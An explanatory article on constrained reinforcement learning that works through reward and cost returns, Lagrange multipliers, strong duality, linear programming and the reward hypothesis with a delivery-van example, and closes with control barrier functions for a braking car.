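# Constrained policy optimisation: reward return, cost return and what defines a constraint

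## What reward return, cost return and a limit are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent still tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it must also keep a separate total, the cost, under a limit set beforehand. A cost can count collisions, units of energy or harmful sentences. Most work in the field concerns safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the field's uses.

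*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. If the arm is free to try anything, it may break itself or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. A reward for finished products doesn't measure this harm, so the designer records it separately and sets a limit on it.

### States, actions, policies and returns

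The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation (for the robot arm, the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the part it holds). The agent takes an action, such as applying a torque to one joint. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The model also includes a probability of starting in each state.

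A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state, it gives every action a probability. Running the policy from a start state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred. The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it.

Most definitions discount this total. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its size, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away keeps 81 per cent of its value. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

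The start state, the policy and the world's response all involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average over them, the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

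### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same process with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. A cost function works just as a reward function does: it attaches a number to every step. The expected total has the same form as before, with the cost c in place of the reward r:

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Achiam and colleagues call this the constraint return. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the plainer pair of names, reward return and cost return, and derives both from one formula for the return of any function of state and action. The constrained problem is then to

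maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the agent's search runs over the set of feasible policies only. With several costs, a policy has to meet every limit, and a saving on one cost does not make up for an excess on another.

A policy whose J_C exceeds the limit d even slightly is infeasible, however much reward it collects. Feasible policies are ranked only by reward return, so staying far below d does not improve a policy's rank. Because J_C is an average over episodes, the cost return of a single episode may exceed d even under a feasible policy.

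A trajectory of three steps shows the arithmetic. Let the discount factor be 0.9, the rewards 2, 1 and 4, and the costs 0, 1 and 0. Then

reward return = 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.14

cost return = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.9

If nothing in the problem is random, these returns equal J(π) and J_C(π). The policy satisfies a cost limit of 1 but not one of 0.5, regardless of its reward return of 6.14.

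### Value functions and advantages, for reward and for cost

Learning algorithms need to know more than the total from the start, because they have to judge individual states and actions along the way. Three functions do this work:

- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.
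- The advantage A(s, a) is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Achiam and colleagues define the cost versions, V_C, Q_C and A_C, by replacing the reward function with the cost function. Recent work such as *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses almost the same definitions. A problem with one reward and two costs therefore has three value functions for each policy.

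Take the three-step trajectory again, and count the totals from each step on, with discounting restarted there:

| Counting from | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 6.14 | 0.9 |
| Second step | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 1 |
| Third step | 4 | 0 |

The state at the second step is better than the state at the third on reward (4.6 against 4) but worse on cost (1 against 0). You can't work out the cost totals from the reward totals, so algorithms keep a separate value function for each, whether they estimate these functions from data or a designer writes them down.

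Reward and cost advantages can also favour different actions. Suppose the second state also offers a cautious action, with reward 0 and cost 0, that leads to the same third state. Its action value is 3.6 for reward and 0 for cost, compared with 4.6 and 1 for the original action. Under a policy that picks each action half the time, the state's value is 4.1 for reward and 0.5 for cost. The original action then has an advantage of +0.5 for both reward and cost, and the cautious action has −0.5 for both. Because a positive advantage is desirable for reward but undesirable for cost, an update based only on reward would shift probability towards the original action, and one based only on cost would shift it towards the cautious action. Many algorithms balance the two with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that is adjusted during training.

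Advantages also give the effect of changing the policy. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that the change in return equals the discounted sum of the new policy's advantages, measured against the old policy, over the states that the new policy visits. In the example, the half-and-half policy has a reward return of 5.69 and a cost return of 0.45, which would satisfy a limit of 0.5. Going back to the original action every time adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to each return, which gives 6.14 and 0.9 again. The identity holds for both cost and reward because it doesn't depend on what the numbers represent.

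### What a constraint needs before it exists

Writing J_C(π) ≤ d takes a few symbols, but each of them hides a decision. Wachi and colleagues gather the parameters into what they call a constraint tuple, which in the commonest case holds the cost function, the discount factor for cost and the threshold. They average the cost over a given distribution of start states. A learner also has to receive the cost somehow, so the full list has five entries:

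1. A cost function, which turns each step into a number. Sometimes a designer can write it as a formula. In other cases the system is too complex for that, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speaks of an implicit constraint, which requires a learned function to check it.
2. An aggregation rule, which turns the step costs into one number. It includes the discount factor for cost, if there is one. As *FISAR* (2020) notes, this can differ from the discount factor for reward, though authors often use a single factor to keep the notation simple.
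3. A limit in the same units as that number. For an electric car on its way to a charging station, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares the energy the car uses with the charge available in the battery. Both are amounts of energy, so the comparison makes sense.
4. The start states and episodes that the average covers.
5. A measurement of the cost that reaches the learner during training.

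An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every state at once, but with a constraint the best policy can depend on the probability of starting in each state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, left and right. (Its constraint is a minimum on a utility, which is equivalent to a maximum on a cost with the sign reversed.) The right-hand state leads only to itself, so the policy is just the probability of choosing "left" in the left-hand state. The best value of that probability changes with the chance of starting on the left, and outside two special cases the best policy has to randomise. For the same reason, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes the best achievable reward as a function of both the start distribution and the limits.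 Loosening a limit never lowers that best reward.

An average over start states can also hide a bad one. If an agent is equally likely to begin in either of two states, and its cost return is 2 from one and 48 from the other, the average is 25, which satisfies a limit of 25. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects to this and requires the limit to hold from each feasible start state separately. Any policy that passes this stricter test also passes the averaged one, but the example shows that the reverse is not true. The mathematics does not determine which version is right. That depends on whether the people exposed to the second start state would accept the lower cost from the first as compensation.

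In the standard setup, the environment returns a reward and a cost at every step, as in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026). Real tasks don't always provide a cost this way. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) deals with costs that take a lot of resources to design or evaluate. Its algorithm infers a cost function from feedback given by a human observer or by a system that computes the cost only on selected trajectories.

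The cost return can be hard to estimate even when the cost signal is good. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) study training that runs many simulated environments at once and updates the policy after short stretches of each. Existing methods usually calculate the cost return from completed episodes, but here the policy may be updated before any episode has ended. When an episode does end, its total includes costs from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. Lim and Yoo start the environments at staggered points of the episode, combine the short stretches into an episode-level estimate, and add a safety margin before comparing it with the limit.

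### Why the aggregation rule matters

Suppose an agent incurs an expected cost of 0.1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. Without discounting, the episode total is 100. With a discount factor γ over N steps, a steady cost gives

0.1 × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ),

and with γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000 the term γ^N is so small that the result is 10 to three decimal places. A limit of 25 therefore accepts this behaviour under one rule and rejects it under the other. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses this formula to turn a permitted rate of dangerous actions, 0.1 a step, into a discounted limit of 10.

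The conversion assumes that the cost falls evenly over the episode. Where it does not, no single factor connects the two totals:

| When the cost falls | Episode total | Discounted total (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of the first 100 steps | 100 | 63.4 |
| 0.1 at every step | 100 | 10 |
| 1 at each of the last 100 steps | 100 | 0.007 |

A discounted limit of 25 rejects only the first pattern. The third has the same hundred units of cost, but its discounted total is close to zero. Discounting rewards is often convenient and harmless, but a collision at step 950 does as much damage as one at step 5, so the undiscounted total is a more natural measure of such harms. The two totals also have different maximums. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total at 0.99 can never exceed 100, while the undiscounted episode total can reach 1,000. A limit of 150 therefore restricts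 only the undiscounted total.

Papers do not always put the limit and the cost return on the same scale. Lim and Yoo say that the two must match, but note that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted episode sum although the theory treats discounted returns. Belouadah and colleagues define a discounted cost return and train with a discount factor of 0.99, but judge safety by comparing the average episode cost with a limit of 25. Their method ends at 24.5 on a simulated ant and 23.7 on one navigation task. If cost is steady over a 1,000-step episode, an episode total of 25 is only 2.5 on the discounted scale. Results so close to 25 therefore suggest that training constrained the episode cost, not the discounted cost return.

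The mismatch also affects guarantees. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls the discounted framework of Achiam and colleagues "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted". It derives a counterpart for the average cost per step, with its own bound on the worst constraint violation after an update.

Discounted and plain totals are only two of the choices. Of the seven common formulations that Wachi and colleagues review, some limit the expected cost at each step, some require the total to stay under the limit with probability 1, and one limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode. This probability is never larger than the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so any limit on the expected number also applies to the probability. Limiting the expected number can be much stricter, though. For example,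 a policy that spends 50 steps in an unsafe area in one episode out of ten, and none in the others, has a probability of 0.1 but an expected number of 5.

A flat ban on certain actions can also be written as a limit on cumulative cost. *FISAR* describes a conversion in which a step costs 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the costs add up without discounting over a finite episode. With a limit of zero, a policy is feasible only if its probability of ever breaking the rule is zero.

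## A two-route delivery problem solved by hand

A delivery van makes one trip a day and can take either of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and the slow route has a reward of 6. The fast route runs past a school, and the town lets the van pass the school on at most 30 per cent of trips on average. To write this as a constrained problem, we give the fast route a cost of 1 and the slow route a cost of 0, and set the limit d to 0.3. Each trip is a complete episode with a single decision, so discounting has no effect.

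A policy here is just a number p, the probability of taking the fast route. Its two returns are

J(p) = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_C(p) = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

The reward return rises with p, so the best feasible policy uses the largest p that the limit allows.

| Policy | Reward return | Cost return | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast 30% of the time | 7.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
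| Fast half the time | 8 | 0.5 | No |
| Always fast | 10 | 1 | No |

An agent that never randomises has only two policies, and only "always slow" is feasible. It earns 6 a trip, 1.2 less than the best randomised policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), randomising never helps, because at least one deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) reaches the highest reward return. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, then some optimal policy randomises so little that it uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The van has one constraint, and its best policy uses two actions where a deterministic policy uses one.

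Randomising can still be hard to defend in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as the problems with a customer-facing system that randomises its choices. A rota with three fast trips in every ten would avoid randomising, but the town would have to apply its limit to each set of ten trips as a whole.

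### Why a fixed penalty fails here

A simpler approach would be to drop the limit and subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each unit of cost. The fast route then pays 10 − w, the slow route still pays 6, and the agent has an ordinary problem with one reward. Policy p earns 6 + (4 − w)p on average, which leaves three possibilities:

- If w is below 4, the agent always takes the fast route, and its cost return of 1 is more than three times the limit.
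- If w is above 4, it always takes the slow route and earns 6, with the whole allowance unused.
- If w is exactly 4, every policy earns 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer p = 0.3 to any other value.

Szepesvári calls the general mistake the "scalarization fallacy". Once the designer fixes the penalty, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy maximises the penalised reward. But if no deterministic policy is optimal in the constrained problem, maximising the penalised reward can give a wrong answer even with the best possible penalty, because the constrained optimum is only one of infinitely many maximisers.

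A fixed penalty can work when a single deterministic policy is optimal, although the designer still has to find the right range. Suppose a third route has a reward of 8.5 and a cost of 0.3. Any penalty between about 2.1 and 8.3 makes it the best choice, and its cost exactly meets the limit. If the town lowers the limit to 0.2, the best policy is again a mixture (the third route two-thirds of the time and the slow route otherwise), and no fixed penalty makes that mixture the only best policy.

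The right penalty also depends on the rewards. With the original pay and a penalty of 5, the van always goes slowly. If the pay for the fast route rises to 12, the break-even penalty becomes 6, so with the same penalty of 5 the van now goes past the school every day. Under the limit, the best policy is still to go fast 30 per cent of the time. The town can set a limit by deciding how many trips past the school it will accept, but to set a penalty it would also have to know how much the van can earn from each trip. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on simulated robots, and Safe RLHF, a 2023 paper on training language models, tested them on text.

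### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Many constrained methods keep the penalty but adjust it as training goes on. They start from a function called the Lagrangian, which for the van is

L(p, λ) = J(p) − λ(J_C(p) − d) = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.3)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. Each unit of cost above the limit lowers the agent's objective by λ, and each unit below the limit raises it by λ. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ can change, but at any given value the agent's best choice is the same as under a fixed penalty of that size, because λd doesn't depend on the policy.

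The multiplier, 4, is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the limit d. For any d between 0 and 1, the best policy has p = d and earns 6 + 4d, so raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the best reward from 7.2 to 7.6. If the town sold this increase, the van's owner could pay up to 0.4 a trip for it without ending up worse off. Above a limit of 1, the multiplier is 0 and extra allowance is worthless, because the van already takes the fast route every time.

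Knowing that λ = 4 doesn't solve the problem, because every policy scores the same at that value. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, any strategy breaks even on average, but only the same even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. In the delivery problem, the opponent sets λ, and will raise it if the van always goes fast, since cost then exceeds the limit, or lower it if the van always goes slowly. Only p = 0.3 gives the opponent no reason to change λ.

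### Adjusting the price during training

In a real problem nobody knows the right price in advance. The usual method starts from a guess and updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + J_C − d)

The multiplier λ rises when the policy's cost return J_C is above the limit d and falls when J_C is below it, but λ never drops below zero. Most implementations multiply J_C − d by a step size, which is 1 in this example. Suppose λ starts at zero and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

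| Update | Price before | Best route | J_C − d | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Fast | +0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | Fast | +0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | Fast | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | Fast | +0.7 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | Fast | +0.7 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | Slow | −0.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 3.9 | Fast | +0.7 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 4.6 | Slow | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | Slow | −0.3 | 4.0 |

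The two routes tie when the price is 4.0. Whichever one the agent picks, the price is back at 4.2 six updates later and the cycle starts again. The agent takes the fast route in three of the ten updates in each cycle. That averages to the optimal 30 per cent, but at any moment its policy is either all fast or all slow. If a designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, it will either break the limit or earn only 6. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 4, but the policy still switches between all fast and all slow.

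Szepesvári simulated a problem of the same kind, with one state and two actions, where the reward falls as the agent uses the first action more often and the constraint requires it at least half the time. He shrank the step sizes of the policy and the multiplier at different rates during training, and only the one with the smaller steps settled at its optimal value. The policy converged when it was the slower of the two, but kept swinging between its two extremes when the multiplier was slower. He remarks that almost all the papers on two-speed methods make the multiplier the slow one. His own version, with the slower policy, still oscillated and converged slowly even on this tiny problem, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works in general.

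He mentions two standard remedies. One is to average over past policies, which gives the right mixture for the van. The other, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Let the marginal penalty on cost be λ + 10(p − 0.3), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0, the agent raises p until this penalty equals its marginal gain of 4, which happens at p = 0.7. The update then adds 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 to λ. At λ = 4, the agent stops at p = 0.3, and the marginal penalty stays at 4. This works because the marginal penalty, unlike a fixed reward for each trip, depends on how often the policy takes the fast route.

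### Strong duality

For each price, take the highest value of L that the agent can reach. It is 10 − 0.7λ for prices up to 4, where the agent goes fast, and 6 + 0.3λ for higher prices, where it goes slowly:

| Price λ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of L | 10 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

None of these values can be below 7.2, because a feasible policy never scores less on L than its own reward return. The lowest is exactly 7.2, the best reward return in the constrained problem. This equality is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap. It justifies searching for a multiplier, because minimising over multipliers gives the correct optimal value. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still describes this form, a minimum over multipliers of a maximum over policies, as the typical way to solve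 a CMDP.

Strong duality is less obvious in problems with many steps, where the return is not a concave function of the policy and the usual theorems of convex optimisation don't apply directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for bounded reward functions when some policy lies strictly inside the limits (Slater's condition). The proof shows that the best reward is a concave function of the limits, because for any two policies that are optimal for different limits, there is a third whose returns lie between theirs. For the van, this function is the straight line 6 + 4d.

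"Always slow" satisfies Slater's condition with a margin of 0.3. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild, because designers usually know of some policy that strictly satisfies the constraint, and uses it to show that the optimal multiplier is bounded. In the van problem, no policy scores more than 7.2 on L at the optimal multiplier λ, and "always slow" scores 6 + 0.3λ, so λ can be at most (7.2 − 6) / 0.3 = 4.

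If the cost limit is zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy has a negative cost and so none can stay strictly below the limit. Strong duality still holds in the van problem, so Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary. However, every Lagrange multiplier from 4 upwards is now optimal, and the update can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

Strong duality for the van also depends on randomising. If the agent may use only the two deterministic policies, the dual values in the table stay the same and their minimum is still 7.2, but the best feasible policy earns 6, which leaves a gap of 1.2. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for deterministic policies in a class of continuous problems, where the returns those policies can reach form a convex set. The van's deterministic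 policies give only two isolated points, reward 6 with cost 0 and reward 10 with cost 1. The paper also warns that an optimal multiplier does not necessarily make an optimal policy easy to find.

### Why the cost signal is necessary

So far the agent has received a cost for every trip. To see whether it needs one, keep the two rewards at 10 and 6, keep the limit at 0.3, and change only the costs:

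| Cost of fast route | Cost of slow route | Feasible values of p | Best p | Reward return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 | 10 |

With no cost, every policy is feasible, so the multiplier stays at zero and the agent always takes the fast route. In the last row the school is on the slow route, so the constraint requires the agent to take the fast route at least 70 per cent of the time, which it would do anyway because that route has the higher reward.

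The rewards are identical in all three rows, so an algorithm given only the rewards cannot produce p = 0.3 in the first and p = 1 in the others. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because the rewards do not depend on which route passes the school. If a perfect driver takes the fast route every day, an observer can't tell whether the slow route has a cost or neither route does. Any method that infers a missing cost from behaviour faces this difficulty.

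A designer could instead lower the reward for the fast route to reflect the harm. The agent would then need no separate cost signal, but only because the designer would already have decided which route was harmful and how much that mattered. The same is true of a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Szepesvári notes that the filter lets the learner concentrate on reward and moves the burden to whoever designs the filter. The method of Rao and colleagues combines reward and safety in one value function, but it also starts from a given safety margin, a number for each state that is negative where the agent has failed. In all three cases, the information about harm comes from outside the task reward.

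### Solving finite problems by linear programming

The van's problem was easy because a policy was a single number. With several states, a change of policy in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others, and the returns become complicated functions of the policy. They are simple functions of something else, the visit frequencies, also called the occupation or occupancy measure:

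x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t)

This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1, and each return is a weighted sum of them:

(1 − γ) J = the sum over all s and a of x(s, a) r(s, a)

The same formula gives J_C, with c in place of r. Not every set of shares is possible, because the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. Writing μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, the condition for each state is

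total share of s = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ × the sum over all s′ and a′ of x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The right-hand side counts starts in s and arrivals from elsewhere. Every term in these formulas is linear in x, so finding the best policy means maximising a linear function under linear conditions, including the cost limit. Standard software solves this linear programme. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total share of s.

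A small extension of the delivery problem shows the method at work. Suppose that after each fast trip the van needs a service the next day, when it can do only a local job that pays 4 and costs nothing. The van starts out ready for either route, the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on the discounted cost return is 3. Let F, S and W be the shares of fast trips, slow trips and service days. The conditions are

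- W = 0.9F, since every service day follows a fast trip
- F + S + W = 1
- F ≤ 0.3, which is the limit of 3 multiplied by 1 − γ

The first two give S = 1 − 1.9F, so the reward 10F + 6S + 4W comes to 6 + 2.2F. The best feasible choice is F = 0.3, S = 0.43 and W = 0.27, with a reward return of 6.66 / 0.1 = 66.6. On days when the van is ready, it should take the fast route with probability 0.3 / 0.73, or about 41 per cent. The multiplier drops from 4 to 2.2 because a fast trip and the local job after it bring in 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, only 2.2 more than the 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 from two slow trips.

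The standard reference for this method is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which describes the full set of achievable frequencies for finite problems, reduces the control problem to a linear programme and derives the dual, whose variables include the multipliers. The idea came from operations research. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) had already set up such a programme for problems with countably many states and actions, and it developed finite approximations because that programme has infinitely many variables. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the programme and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

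Most of dynamic programming depends on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that an optimal policy remains optimal from any state it reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a limit on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate this principle. Suppose a coin toss assigns the van permanently to one of two towns. The slow route gives a reward of 6 in both, and the fast route gives 10 in the first town and 8 in the second. If the van may take the fast route at most 30 per cent of the time, averaged over both outcomes of the toss, the best policy takes it 60 per cent of the time in the first town and never in the second. Once the van is in the first town, that is twice what the same limit would allow, so the policy is no longer optimal. According to the paper, the problem disappears if the limit applies to each path the process follows,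 which here would mean taking the fast route 30 per cent of the time in each town.

With a single constraint and randomised policies, it is easy to check whether any feasible policy exists by finding the lowest possible cost return and comparing it with the limit. If policies must be deterministic, the check is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Szepesvári explains a proof by Eugene Feinberg that turns a road map into a constrained problem. Towns are states, roads are actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. If it returns home every N steps, its return is 1 / (1 − γ^N). Setting both a minimum and a maximum on this return forces N to equal the number of towns. A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by visiting every town once before it comes home, and deciding whether a map has such a tour is a well-known hard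 problem. Feinberg also proved hardness for problems with many constraints that each have a different discount factor.

The linear programme has one variable for each pair of state and action, and it needs the probability of every transition. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, and its designers rarely know the probabilities. Algorithms for such problems have to estimate the returns from experience.

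### Can a single reward express a constrained goal?

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Constrained problems look like counterexamples, and several papers have worked out in what sense they are. The answer depends largely on what it means for a reward to "express" a goal.

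Szepesvári points out that a CMDP generally can't be turned into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and a CMDP may not. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting unless the problem has no constraints on value. Yet his algorithm improves the policy at each step using a single weighted sum of the rewards, with only the weights changing between steps. He therefore favours studying single-reward problems first, since good methods for them can carry over to constrained problems.

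Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test. A reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does, with the same states, actions, transitions, start distribution and discount factor. The reward may depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markovian" means here. They rank policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that reach it by a second return. If any reward reproduces the ranking of a goal built from several rewards, they prove, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. For the constrained ranking no reward works unless one of three things is true:

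1. The constraint reward and the main reward already rank all policies identically.
2. No policy gets above the threshold.
3. No policy falls below it.

None of these holds for the van, as a short proof shows. Any single reward gives policy p an expected value of the form a + bp. The constrained ranking puts p = 0.3 above p = 0, so b would have to be positive. It also puts p = 0 above p = 0.31, which breaks the limit, so b would have to be negative. Since b can't be both, no single reward produces this ranking. The proof doesn't depend on how Skalse and Abate chose to rank the infeasible policies among themselves.

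A limit of zero falls under the second exception, since no policy can have a cost below zero. For the two-route van, ranking policies by cost alone gives the right order, but this fails if we add a second slow route with reward 5 and cost 0. The constrained ranking puts the slow route with reward 6 above the new one, while cost alone ranks them equally. No other single reward gives the full order either, because it would have to rank every mixture with even a tiny chance of the fast route below the route with reward 5. The theorem therefore leaves the exceptions open, and a single reward may or may not work in them.

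The result would be different if a reward only had to make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. They prefer the stricter test because training on hard problems rarely finds the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters. This is a fair point for robots, but for a problem small enough to solve exactly, the weaker test may be enough. Under that test, a penalty above 4 expresses a flat ban on the fast route.

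Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, requires only that the rewards separate a finite list of acceptable policies from a list of unacceptable ones. One reward with one threshold can do this if and only if no mixture of the acceptable policies has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of the unacceptable ones. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can do it under a weaker condition, that no single unacceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. Suppose the 30 per cent policy is acceptable, and "always fast" and "always slow" are unacceptable. The acceptable policy is a mixture of the two unacceptable ones, so one reward with one threshold can't separate it from them. Requiring both a cost return of at most 0.3 and a reward return of at least 7 does separate them.

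In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent the preference if and only if the preference obeys five axioms. Completeness and transitivity require a consistent ranking of all the distributions. A new axiom governs how adding the same step to the start of two histories changes the strength of the preference between them. Constrained goals can break the remaining two axioms, independence and continuity.

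Independence requires that if A is better than B, then A mixed with C is better than B mixed with C in the same proportions. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample with four histories, and the van problem is a simpler one. "Always slow" beats "always fast", because only the slow policy is feasible. If we mix each of them with "always slow", using the original policy 20 per cent of the time, the first mixture is still always slow and earns 6. The second goes fast 20 per cent of the time, which is feasible, and earns 6.8, so the preference reverses.

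Continuity also fails. The 30 per cent policy is better than "always slow", which is better than "always fast". Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst policies to be exactly as good as the middle one. But adding even a small chance of "always fast" to the 30 per cent policy breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than "always slow".

Letting the reward depend on the history does not repair these failures, because preferences must satisfy independence and continuity to be represented by the expected value of any score over whole histories. History-dependent rewards do help with other problems. *Multi-Objective Agency Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* shows that they are necessary for combining several objectives when their discount factors may differ.

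Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting it. A defender of the hypothesis can still argue that a preference which breaks independence is a badly formed goal. If every fast trip past the school does the same small harm, the thirty-first in a hundred is no worse than the thirtieth, and a fixed penalty per trip describes the situation better than a sudden limit. But the town's rule creates a sudden change at 30 per cent, as do budgets, permits and many laws. A van owner who wants to earn as much as possible within the rule has a coherent aim, and no single reward per trip ranks the policies according to that aim.

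## A braking car: cost values learned from data or written by hand

The delivery van incurs its cost on the same trip as the choice that causes it, but in many problems the cost comes later. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a straight road. It cannot steer, and its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If an obstacle is 35 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 7 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

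Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the step on which the car hits the obstacle, which ends the episode, and a cost of 0 to every other step. For the next 2.6 seconds the cost signal stays at 0. The cost value V_C, which looks ahead, is already 1. (A discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second would lower it to just under 0.8.)

A designer can write either function by hand. The one-step cost only requires a definition of a collision, while the cost value also requires a prediction of how the car will move and what the policy will do. For a car that brakes fully from now on, V_C is 1 if v²/(2b) exceeds the distance to the obstacle and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that brakes later can have a different value in the same state. With the obstacle 50 m away, a car that brakes fully now stops in time, but one that waits a second first has only 30 m left and will crash.

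### Barrier functions

Control engineers have long written functions of this kind. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always uses such a control therefore never leaves the set.

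For the car, a suitable h is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2b), which is the number of metres to spare after a full stop. If a is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition becomes a ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s it allows the following:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
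| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 35 m | −5 m | −6.25 m/s² (beyond the brakes) |

A safety filter can enforce this table on any policy by replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. At 50 m, if the policy's action is to hold speed, the filter applies moderate braking instead. Ames and colleagues find the replacement by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

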